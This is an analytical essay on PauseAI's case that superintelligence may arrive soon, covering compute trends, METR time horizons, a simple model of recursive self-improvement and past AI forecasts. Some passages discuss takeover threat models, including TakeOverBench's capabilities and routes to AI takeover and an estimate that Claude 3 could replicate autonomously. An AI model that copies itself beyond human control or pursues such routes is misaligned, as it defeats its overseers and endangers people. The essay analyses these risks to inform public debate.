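# PauseAI's argument that superintelligence may arrive sooner than most think

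## What PauseAI's urgency page says

PauseAI is an international campaign group that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and democracies can control them. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, had published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of their largest models for six months. PauseAI wants a halt with no fixed end. It explains the urgency on a page of its website titled *Why we might have superintelligence sooner than most think* (the urgency page). PauseAI argues there that AI far more capable than any human could be close, perhaps only months away, and that nobody would know how to control it.

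PauseAI's local volunteer groups organise protests, lobby politicians and inform the public, and a nonprofit coordinates them. Seven people came to the first protest, in Brussels, Meindertsma recalled in *Should we pause AI development* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview. By the time of that interview, the largest protest had drawn perhaps 20. More than 300 people marched through London in February 2026, according to PauseAI (2026), whose British branch organised the march with other groups. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to that branch within days in September, after news stories about AI agents hacking companies. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) put the turnout at a PauseAI rally on 21 November at around 1,000. All this has cost under $600,000 in three years, across more than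 15 countries, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* by da Rui and Fournes. Fournes is the group's chief executive. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders.

In its *FAQ*, PauseAI limits its proposed ban to more powerful versions of the largest general-purpose AI systems and expects almost all existing AI to stay legal. PauseAI (2024) asked for a treaty to enforce a ban on models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

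### Terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI about as capable as humans across most intellectual tasks. A superintelligence is much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) draws much the same distinction in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*, but usage varies, and PauseAI does not define superintelligence on the urgency page. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Meindertsma for Clearer Thinking, suggested a lower threshold of being better than 99% of people at 99% of tasks. An AI could meet that threshold and still be worse at AI research than the few hundred best researchers, and PauseAI's argument depends on people of that calibre.

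Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. The "alignment problem" is that nobody yet has a method for this that anyone would trust with a superintelligence. Alignment is separate from capability. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that a perfectly aligned model can be dangerous, for instance when it obediently helps a malicious user, and that a misaligned model can be harmless. On its urgency page, PauseAI mainly fears a system that is both misaligned and far more capable than the people who would have to stop it.

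Timelines are estimates of when a given level of AI will arrive, usually given as ranges. PauseAI's *Timelines to AGI*, a companion page that collects other people's forecasts, lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's range as 2028 to 2043, with 90% confidence. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the frontier models of 2024 are well behind those of 2026.

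### The argument in PauseAI's own order

PauseAI first argues that people need some idea of when superintelligence might come so they can prepare. It says that AI models already outperform people in many domains, though luckily not in all, and that humanity runs a risk of extinction if superintelligence comes before the alignment problem is solved.

PauseAI's first reason to expect superintelligence early is that the inputs to AI are growing and improving. Companies are buying more and faster chips (Meta had announced 600,000 for its next models, compared with the 10,000 used for ChatGPT) and training on more and better data. Researchers keep finding better algorithms. PauseAI also counts better "runtimes", the software around a finished model that lets it look things up, plan, or work through a task in steps. It argues that each improvement multiplies the effect of the others, so capability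 grows exponentially. PauseAI thinks it is "entirely possible" that scaling alone will produce dangerous capabilities within a year or two, and that all these improvements together could do so sooner.

The page then cites forecasts that AI progress outpaced. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 expected it would be 17 years before AI could write a bestseller, but by 2023 a professor in China had won a prize in a literary competition with a book written by AI. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted date for "weak AGI", which requires one system to pass four named tests, moved from 2057 to 2026 in about three years. PauseAI says weak AGI is already here, but by its own count GPT-4 had passed only two of the four tests, with the other two "in reach", so the claim is stronger than the evidence PauseAI gives.

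Why would so many people be wrong in the same direction? PauseAI offers four explanations:

- News about AI arrives faster than anyone can follow it.
- People move the goalposts: chess was the great test of machine intelligence until a computer beat Kasparov, and then Go was.
- Humans like to feel special and resist evidence that they are not.
- Intuition handles exponential growth badly, as psychological studies have found.

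All four are plausible as psychology, but none is evidence about AI itself. They matter only if people really have been underestimating AI, and the evidence for that has to come from the forecasts. They also don't show how large the error is. Someone who accepts all four could reasonably move their guess for superintelligence from 2060 to 2050, or to next year.

PauseAI then names two abilities that AI lacked at the time of writing: hacking better than the best hackers and doing AI research as well as the best researchers. It says gaining either would bring "a new regime of increased risk". PauseAI calls the research level the Ilya threshold, after Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI. An AI past this threshold could improve itself, and the improved version could do the same, a process called recursive self-improvement. If the cycles ran fast enough, they would cause an intelligence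 explosion, a very rapid rise in capability.

PauseAI ends the page by saying that nobody knows how to align such an AI, and that even OpenAI admits this. It then cites estimates from two insiders. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 30% chance that its model Claude 3 could replicate autonomously, meaning copy itself and keep running without human help, if someone fine-tuned and prompted it cleverly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a 15% chance of AGI in 2024. Because nobody can say when an AI will cross the Ilya threshold and the stakes are so high, PauseAI wants people to act on the small chance that this is months away and pause frontier development immediately.

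### The argument as five premises

Stripped of its examples, the case comes to this:

1. Chips, data and algorithms improve together, so AI capability grows exponentially.
2. Forecasters have put AI milestones too late, and people in general tend to underestimate AI.
3. An AI past the Ilya threshold could improve itself fast.
4. Nobody knows when that will happen, and there is a small chance that it is months away.
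5. Nobody knows how to align such an AI, and a misaligned one would probably be catastrophic.

From these PauseAI concludes that the world must pause frontier AI development now.

PauseAI's argument depends more on self-improvement than on exponential growth or the record of late forecasts. Those two premises are meant to make a short wait believable, but the small chance in premise 4 could remain without either. If spending on chips levelled off next year, PauseAI could still answer that nobody can rule out a sudden advance in algorithms. Self-improvement is what connects an AI that is merely excellent at one profession to a superintelligence a few months later. Without it, the Ilya threshold would be one more milestone, with superintelligence still further off. PauseAI's wording is also inconsistent unless self-improvement is quick. The urgency page says the Ilya threshold may be months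 away, whereas the summary in PauseAI's site index says humanity is possibly "very close to a superintelligence". Those claims are the same only if one soon leads to the other.

PauseAI's own pages appear inconsistent on premise 2. In *Timelines to AGI*, PauseAI writes that past expert predictions about AI proved "overly optimistic". That would ordinarily mean experts expected AI too soon, the opposite of what premise 2 needs. The two statements may be about different periods, since researchers in the 1960s were famously overconfident, but PauseAI does not say so.

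Premise 5 is that catastrophe is likely if a superintelligence is misaligned. The survey figures PauseAI quotes in its FAQ are estimates of the overall chance that superintelligent AI causes very bad outcomes. AI safety researchers' answers range from 2% to 97%, with an average of 30%, while AI researchers in general give a mean of about 14% and a median of 5%. PauseAI concedes that selection may bias both groups, since people worried about AI go into safety research and people hopeful about it go into AI. A researcher could answer 5% and still accept premise 5 if they expect someone to solve alignment in time.

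### A possibility, with no date attached

On the urgency page, PauseAI says that superintelligence "could" or "might" come soon, not that it will, and calls the chance of having only months "small". The FAQ likewise says that superintelligence "might take months, it might take decades", and that PauseAI does not regard current models, or probably most of the next ones, as an existential threat. The nearest thing to a date is the year or two mentioned in the passage on scaling, which refers to dangerous capabilities in general. The only percentages about future AI are Mann's and Kokotajlo's, and neither is about superintelligence. One concerns AI that can copy itself, which need not be highly intelligent, and the other concerns AGI, which usually means human-level AI.

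PauseAI opens by calling an estimated range of dates essential but doesn't give one. A small chance could mean one in five or one in ten thousand, and a reader weighing the downsides of a worldwide halt would want to know which. PauseAI would presumably reply that nobody can honestly give a number. In *Timelines to AGI*, it recommends erring on the side of caution and acting as if AGI could come in the next few months, whatever the forecasts.

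The page's conclusion doesn't help to date the argument, because "months away" would read the same in any year, but its examples do. PauseAI calls Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024, the company's latest model, treats AGI "in 2024" as an open question, and says Meta is buying its 600,000 chips "this year". It also describes Sutskever as a *former* chief scientist, and he left OpenAI in May 2024. Most of the text therefore dates from the first half of that year. A copy stored on 4 January 2026 has at least one later edit, a change in the Metaculus date from 2027 to 2026, but still describes Claude 3 as the latest model. In May 2026, a preview of PauseAI's site index listed the page under the same title, with a summary that mentions a "small but realistic chance". There is no sign of a rewritten version since.

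### TakeOverBench

On 22 January 2026, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to inform public debate about extinction risks, launched TakeOverBench, a website that tracks how far AI has come towards being able to take control from humans. Otto (2026) explains in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* that the project starts from nine dangerous capabilities that researchers listed in 2023, including cyber-offense, deception, long-horizon planning, AI development and self-proliferation. The team looked for public benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing models, for each capability. The timeline on the home page shows all of the capabilities except deception.

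PauseAI set two thresholds in 2024, one for hacking and one for AI research, and both abilities now have benchmark scores. In spring 2026, TakeOverBench listed a best result of 55% on CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, and 61% on MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering. Neither score shows how close AI is to the Ilya threshold. Good engineering on well-defined problems is some way from the research that made Sutskever famous, and the scores were six and four months old. One benchmark on the site had not been updated for 13 months.

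TakeOverBench also sets out four routes to a takeover and the capabilities each would need. Takeover with weapons of mass destruction requires seven capabilities, while takeover by self-improvement requires only AI development. The self-improvement route is another form of premise 3, because an AI good enough at building AI could acquire the remaining abilities by itself.

The meaning of the percentages is less clear. When a reader asked whether a score of 100% would amount to a takeover, Otto answered "Not really", because nobody knows how capable an AI would have to be. The chart for long-horizon planning, for example, uses a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It measures how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the AI completes half the time. At launch, eight-hour tasks counted as 100%. Thomas Kwa of METR objected in the comments that eight hours was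 too little autonomy for a takeover and that METR's own working lower bound was 40 hours. He then described that figure more cautiously, as an initial guess at a warning threshold. Within a week the team had moved the 100% mark to 40 hours, which lowered the score of a model that could manage four-hour tasks from 50% to 10%.

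## Why AI progress might speed up: growing inputs and self-improvement

Chips, data and algorithms have all kept improving since PauseAI wrote its urgency page, so the factual half of premise 1 is well supported, though some of PauseAI's examples are weak. The weakest compares Meta's 600,000 chips with the 10,000 behind ChatGPT, a 60-fold difference. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced in January 2024 that the company would own about 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year, and that all its chips together would equal almost 600,000 H100s. That total covered everything Meta used chips for. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, reports that the company used up to 16,000 H100s to train the largest model it released that year. Comparing one training run with another gives a 1.6-fold difference in the number of chips, although the newer chips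 were also faster.

The figure for GPT-3's training data has a similar problem. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reports that OpenAI downloaded 45 terabytes of web text but kept only about 570 gigabytes after filtering.

Two of PauseAI's speed figures are about running a finished model, not training one. Groq built its chips for running models, so "13x faster" refers to how quickly a chatbot answers. The fivefold gain for Mamba, an alternative to the Transformer design behind most language models, is also a gain in running speed. Faster running lets AI agents finish work sooner and helps with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from huge numbers of attempts at a task. But multiplying these figures by the growth in training chips would not give a valid rate of progress.

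### Effective compute

Researchers combine the inputs into a quantity called effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods. Suppose a company trains this year's model with four times as much computing power as last year's, and its better algorithms and data would let it match last year's model with a sixth of the computing power. Its effective compute has then grown 24-fold (4 × 6). PauseAI is right that these inputs compound.

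The sixfold figure is close to the yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The fourfold figure may be too high for recent growth in computing, at least at Anthropic. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25. On those numbers, computing per training run grew at most about fivefold in three years. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability.

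PauseAI's argument is stronger in one way if most AI progress comes from better algorithms, because AI could then keep improving even if companies stopped buying more chips, and a sudden advance is easier to imagine. But researchers need computing power to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### From inputs to ability

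Compounding inputs don't imply the "exponential growth in AI capabilities" that PauseAI infers from them. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a language model's prediction error falls as a power of the computing used for training, with an exponent of about 0.05. A 24-fold rise in computing therefore cuts the error by about 15% (24^−0.05 ≈ 0.85). Halving the error takes about a million (2^20) times as much computing, which is more than four years' growth at 24-fold a year.

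Nobody has a formula for how much more a model can do after a 15% cut in error. Small drops in error have come with large gains in ability, but the error only measures how well a model predicts text. It also doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later in training and teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Exponential growth in inputs is therefore compatible with almost any growth in ability on a particular task, so researchers have to measure that ability directly.

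The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen steeply, so a company can now run far more copies of a model, for longer, on the same budget. This makes what PauseAI calls "better runtimes" more valuable, though reaching the same score at a lower cost does not mean that models have become more capable.

METR's time horizon, the task-length measure that TakeOverBench uses for planning, is closer to what PauseAI needs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a statement from June 2026, puts it at about four minutes for the best Claude model of March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure at the time. The time horizon's doubling time had shortened from about seven months to about four.

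In METR's latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continued for some abilities, but that models remained weaker at work that needs judgment.

The doubling time in this trend looks solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI.Lengthening the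 horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the jump in horizons between 2024 and 2025 came from progress through that easier range.

A bigger worry is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the horizons implied by benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google saw in their own work. At 80% reliability, the benchmark figure was 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's own horizon had also grown much more slowly since June than the trend predicts. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but those measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. AI's ability has grown exponentially on checkable tasks,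 but the evidence of such growth is much weaker for messier work, which research often involves.

### The Ilya threshold

PauseAI sets the Ilya threshold at the point where AI outdoes researchers like Sutskever, then says that an AI able to make "meaningful contributions" to algorithms is likely to be able to improve itself. Making meaningful contributions is far easier than outdoing top researchers, and AI has already done it. PauseAI conflates three situations: AI helps human researchers, AI matches the best of them, and AI improves itself with no humans involved.

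Either of these can happen without the other. An AI might choose experiments better than Sutskever and still have to wait for people to give it chips and approve its training runs. Or a company might hand the whole process to many AIs that are each only competent. Anthropic thinks competent AIs could achieve a lot, since ideas like the Transformer arrive years apart. In between, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

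PauseAI says a round of self-improvement might take weeks, as GPT-3's training did (34 days), or minutes if the AI improves its own runtime. A change to the surrounding software could take minutes, but most of the gains from better algorithms arrive only after a company trains a new model. In August, the AI Futures Project corrected its forecasting model to account for the training needed to apply software improvements, and found very fast takeoffs less likely as a result (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

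### When self-improvement speeds up

Even full self-improvement need not cause an explosion. Whether it does depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find, as a simple model shows. Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much it achieves with a given amount of computing, and let I be the total research effort so far. Assume that S = I^r, where r measures the returns to research, and that AI does all the research, so new effort arrives at a rate proportional to S.

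To double S, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Once S has doubled, the AI supplies effort twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones go like this:

| r | Ratio of each doubling time to the last | First four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 12, 16, 22, 29 |
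| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 12, 10, 8, 6 |

If r is below 1, AI keeps improving itself but progress slows down. At an r of 1.5, the doublings come so fast that S becomes infinite in the formula after 58 months. In reality, some limit outside the model would stop the growth before then.

Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), used a median of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The outcomes in that range run from self-improvement that dies out to an explosion much faster than the one in the last row of the table.

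The model also assumes that twice as much AI labour means twice as much research. But AI research needs experiments, and experiments need computing power, which software can't create. If doubling S multiplies the research rate by only 2^a, with a less than 1, because chips are scarce, the ratio becomes 2^(1/r − a). When a is 0.5, even an r of 1.5 gives a ratio of 1.12, so progress slows. An explosion would then need r above 2. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this bottleneck in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from four AI companies. Labour could substitute for computing power in one version of their analysis, but not in the version that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. Premise 3 is therefore plausible but unsettled, because nobody has measured r or a precisely enough to say that self-improvement would be fast.

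### How near AI was in late 2026

AI looks closer to out-hacking the best hackers than to out-researching the best researchers, the two danger lines PauseAI draws. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a project to secure important software, so many that fixing them became the slow part. No human hacker works at that rate. But out-hacking the best people also means breaking into defended systems and staying hidden, which this figure doesn't measure. September's news of AI agents hacking companies shows that they can carry out real intrusions, though not that they do it better than elite hackers. AI has probably passed the best hackers at finding flaws, but may not have at breaking in and staying hidden.

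AI now does more than help with research. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In a standard exercise, Mythos Preview made a small training program run about 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern's performance is uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

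METR has made the best attempt so far to estimate how much AI is speeding up AI development. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, Lorica noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

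The estimate depends heavily on the analysis, however. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check much of it because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. We also can't infer r from a doubled pace, since a much better tool speeds research up once whether or not further speedups follow, and people at Anthropic still choose the goals.

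Anthropic says of full recursive self-improvement that "we are not there yet", because AI still falls short in judging which problems matter, which results to trust, and when to give up on an idea. The company tested this judgment on 129 moments when a human researcher had taken a wrong turn. Mythos Preview proposed a better next step 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. When the researcher's next step was strong, the models proposed a better one only about 20% of the time.

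AI models have done less well on other tests of judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs clearly useful. In another METR test, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reported. A defender of premise 3 could answer that judging philosophy is unlike ordinary AI research, where ideas can be tested by experiment. That is a fair reply if there are enough chips to run the experiments.

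AI researchers disagree along much the same lines. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Twenty named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. But people at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to it, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Limited computing power came up in 11 interviews. The sample wasn't random (182 people were invited). To explain the disagreement, company researchers said academics hadn't seen the progress up close, while sceptics said companies have an incentive to impress investors.

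The boldest recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, whose authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, the source of PauseAI's 15% figure for AGI in 2024. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. This differs slightly from the Ilya threshold because it compares whole workforces, and a vast number of fast, cheap AIs might outperform the human researchers even if none of them individually matched Sutskever. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of reaching this point before 2029.

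METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues took it to imply that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of that speedup was less than 4%. The model may well have been wrong, but the measurement may also be wrong. If the true acceleration is METR's lower figure of 1.4 and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI has made progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

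## Do forecasts put advanced AI too late?

Since about 2022, AI has mostly progressed faster than forecasters expected, especially in mathematics and programming. This supports premise 2, but PauseAI's own two examples are weak evidence for it, and some older forecasts predicted advances too early while others predicted them too late.

### The bestseller

PauseAI says that AI researchers in 2022 expected to wait 17 years for an AI that could write a *New York Times* bestseller. The researchers were answering AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which drew 738 responses. The length of the wait depends on how one combines their answers. *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), blogger Scott Alexander's essay grading these surveys, gives the median answer as 2032, ten years after the survey. Estimates from an earlier survey, in 2016, vary in the same way. Alexander gives 2046 for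 the bestseller, while *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports 2059.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues, who reran the survey in 2023, describe the milestone as a novel or short story good enough to reach the bestseller list. They told respondents to count a task as feasible once a leading lab could build an AI to do it within a year, even if the lab chose not to. The milestone can therefore be met without anyone publishing or selling the book, as long as the writing is good enough.

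The Chinese text was a 5,915-word short story called *The Land of Machine Memories*. Shen Yang, a journalism professor at Tsinghua University, produced it in about three hours with 66 rounds of prompting, then entered it in a science fiction competition in Jiangsu province. The competition is mainly for beginners aged 14 to 45, according to China Daily's *Possible indicator of things to come* (2024). Of nearly 200 entries, 90 won prizes. Shen's story took one of 18 second prizes because three of the six judges voted for it. The organiser had invited Shen to enter and hadn't told the judges that an AI wrote the story. Locus' *AI-Generated Novel Wins Chinese Competition* (2024) adds that Shen did some editing. One judge found the story disjointed but still gave it 72 points, while some human entries got 27.

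This shows that in 2023 an AI could write better than many beginners. A bestseller competes with books by professionals, so the prize is weak evidence about whether the forecast was wrong.

PauseAI could have found better evidence in the same survey. By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine of the survey's 32 milestones by mid-2023, all of them before the predicted date. Eight came so early that the researchers had given them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. ChatGPT alone met five, three months after the survey closed, and the researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years. They even predicted that AI would play poker at championship level in 2027, which it had done in 2019. (None of the milestones could have been late yet, because the earliest predicted date was 2024.)

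The 2016 survey had been much more accurate. Of the milestones Alexander could grade, six came earlier than predicted and six later. AI had not beaten the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by 2023, though the researchers had been 90% sure it would.

### Weak AGI on Metaculus

PauseAI's other example is Metaculus's question about weak AGI, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). An AI has to pass four tests:

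- **Turing test:** reliably pass for human in a text conversation, to the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots.
- **Winograd schemas:** score at least 90% on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to resolve.
- **SAT mathematics:** match the 75th percentile of students on the full mathematics section of the American college entrance exam. The AI must work from images of the pages and have fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
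- **Montezuma's Revenge:** learn this Atari game from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

One unified system has to pass all four and be able to explain what it is doing, so a developer can't bundle four specialised programs together.

PauseAI says GPT-4 passes the Winograd and SAT tests "with certainty". Its SAT figures of 93% for reading and 89% for mathematics are percentile ranks, not scores. The reading result is irrelevant to the weak AGI question, and the mathematics rank is above the threshold. But the question also allows no more than nine SAT exams in the training data, which PauseAI doesn't mention, and the huge amount of web text GPT-4 learned from may well have included more. GPT-4 therefore passed at most two of the tests, which isn't enough to count as weak AGI under the question's terms.

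The other two tests took longer. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat with a human and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then pick the human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was prompted to adopt a persona, people picked it 73% of the time. Only the Atari game was left by February 2026, according to Blockchain News's summary of a post by the researcher Ethan Mollick. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played the game in September.

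PauseAI dates the forecast of 2057 to around 2021, so the forecasters expected the last test to take roughly 36 years. If Astra's play satisfies the conditions, AI passed that test after about five and a half years, and the forecasters overestimated the time by a factor of about six. PauseAI's factor of ten depends on counting GPT-4 as a pass.

Being wrong by a factor of six is still terrible, but starting from 2057 makes the argument look stronger. According to Alexander, the median forecast began at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3 came out in 2020, climbed most of the way back "for approximately no reason", and plunged again in April 2022. Anyone who relied on the 2033 forecast in 2020 would have been wrong by a factor of about two.

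Later medians were much closer, and one was too early. The early one, 18 October 2025, was the median when a user opened the play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* on Manifold. The median was May 2027 in December 2024 and October 2027 in October 2025. By March 2026 it had moved to April 2028, about two years away, though Astra was six months away. Some of that delay may have nothing to do with AI's ability. One leading forecaster told Metaculus that the main doubt was whether anybody would run all four tests on one system.

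The tests also don't show that an AI is general in any sense that matters for PauseAI's argument. The psychologist Gary Marcus makes a similar objection in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Astra did extremely well on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, which Marcus calls impressive but not proof of AGI, because he expects plenty of trouble with open-ended work in the real world. A defender of the Metaculus question can point to its unified-system rule and argue that a single AI that converses, does mathematics, learns a video game and explains itself must be fairly general. This answers the charge that the tests measure only four separate skills, but it doesn't show that the AI can do research, and none of the tests measures danger.

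### The record since 2022

Forecasters did worst on mathematics. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who have long disagreed about the speed of AI progress, were closer. Christiano said under 8% and Yudkowsky over 16%, as recorded in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Google DeepMind's AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

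*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared groups of forecasters over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. In a December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a great unsolved mathematics problem in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

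Company leaders were the exception, as their forecasts were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they predict something within six months, it should be read as six to 18 months. Forecasters were also right not to expect large effects on GDP and employment by now.

Ajeya Cotra, who has forecast AI for years, published ten predictions for 2026 in January and scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence (2026), a newsletter. Five were tasks she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five were harder ones at 20%. If those odds were right, about five of the ten should come true by December, or roughly three by mid-August. On a generous reading, AI had managed four:

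- It had beaten Pokémon games about as well as a ten-year-old.
- It had solved the hardest Olympiad problem.
- It could probably make a passable visual novel.
- It had produced mathematics worthy of a top journal, though perhaps not the written paper.

Cotra estimates that milestones are arriving 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. But AI was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests, and she couldn't tell whether it could manage a child's birthday party. She notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI.

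Many people have overestimated how quickly AI would progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most publicized predictions and had settled five by September. Only the prediction of the Olympiad gold was correct. The other four were Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code that year. Highly publicized predictions are usually bold, so a high failure rate is unsurprising. Amodei's, at least, looks more early than wrong, since Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026.

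### Kokotajlo's 15% and Mann's 30%

Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by the end of 2024 at 15%, and it did not arrive. This is very weak evidence about his judgment, because he also thought AGI would probably not arrive by then. Suppose someone trusted Kokotajlo and a sceptic equally, and the sceptic had put the chance at 1%. Kokotajlo's forecast implied an 85% chance of no AGI, and the sceptic's implied 99%. After 2024, trust in Kokotajlo should fall from 50% to about 46% (0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.99)). It would take about ten independent failures of this kind to reduce it to 18%.

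His wider record is good. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, though its dates were still too early.

Ben Mann's 30% was about whether Claude 3 could already replicate autonomously when he spoke, not about a future event. Waiting can't settle that question, because the only way to find out is a serious attempt to get the model to do it.

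### Why forecasters were late

Psychologists have good evidence that people misjudge exponential growth. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend rapidly rising series of numbers by intuition. Often two-thirds of them gave answers below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them didn't help. Professional forecasters can plot the data, so the bias should be weaker in them, but Todd admits to a version of it. He hadn't appreciated that, on a steady trend, a benchmark score rising from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one rising from 10% to 20%.

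The evidence that people move the goalposts for AI and like to feel special is less direct. Santoro and Monin found in *The AI Effect* (2023) that after reading about advances in AI, people rated distinctively human traits as more essential to being human. This fits PauseAI's account, but someone can redefine what makes humans special without changing their forecast of when AI will do research.

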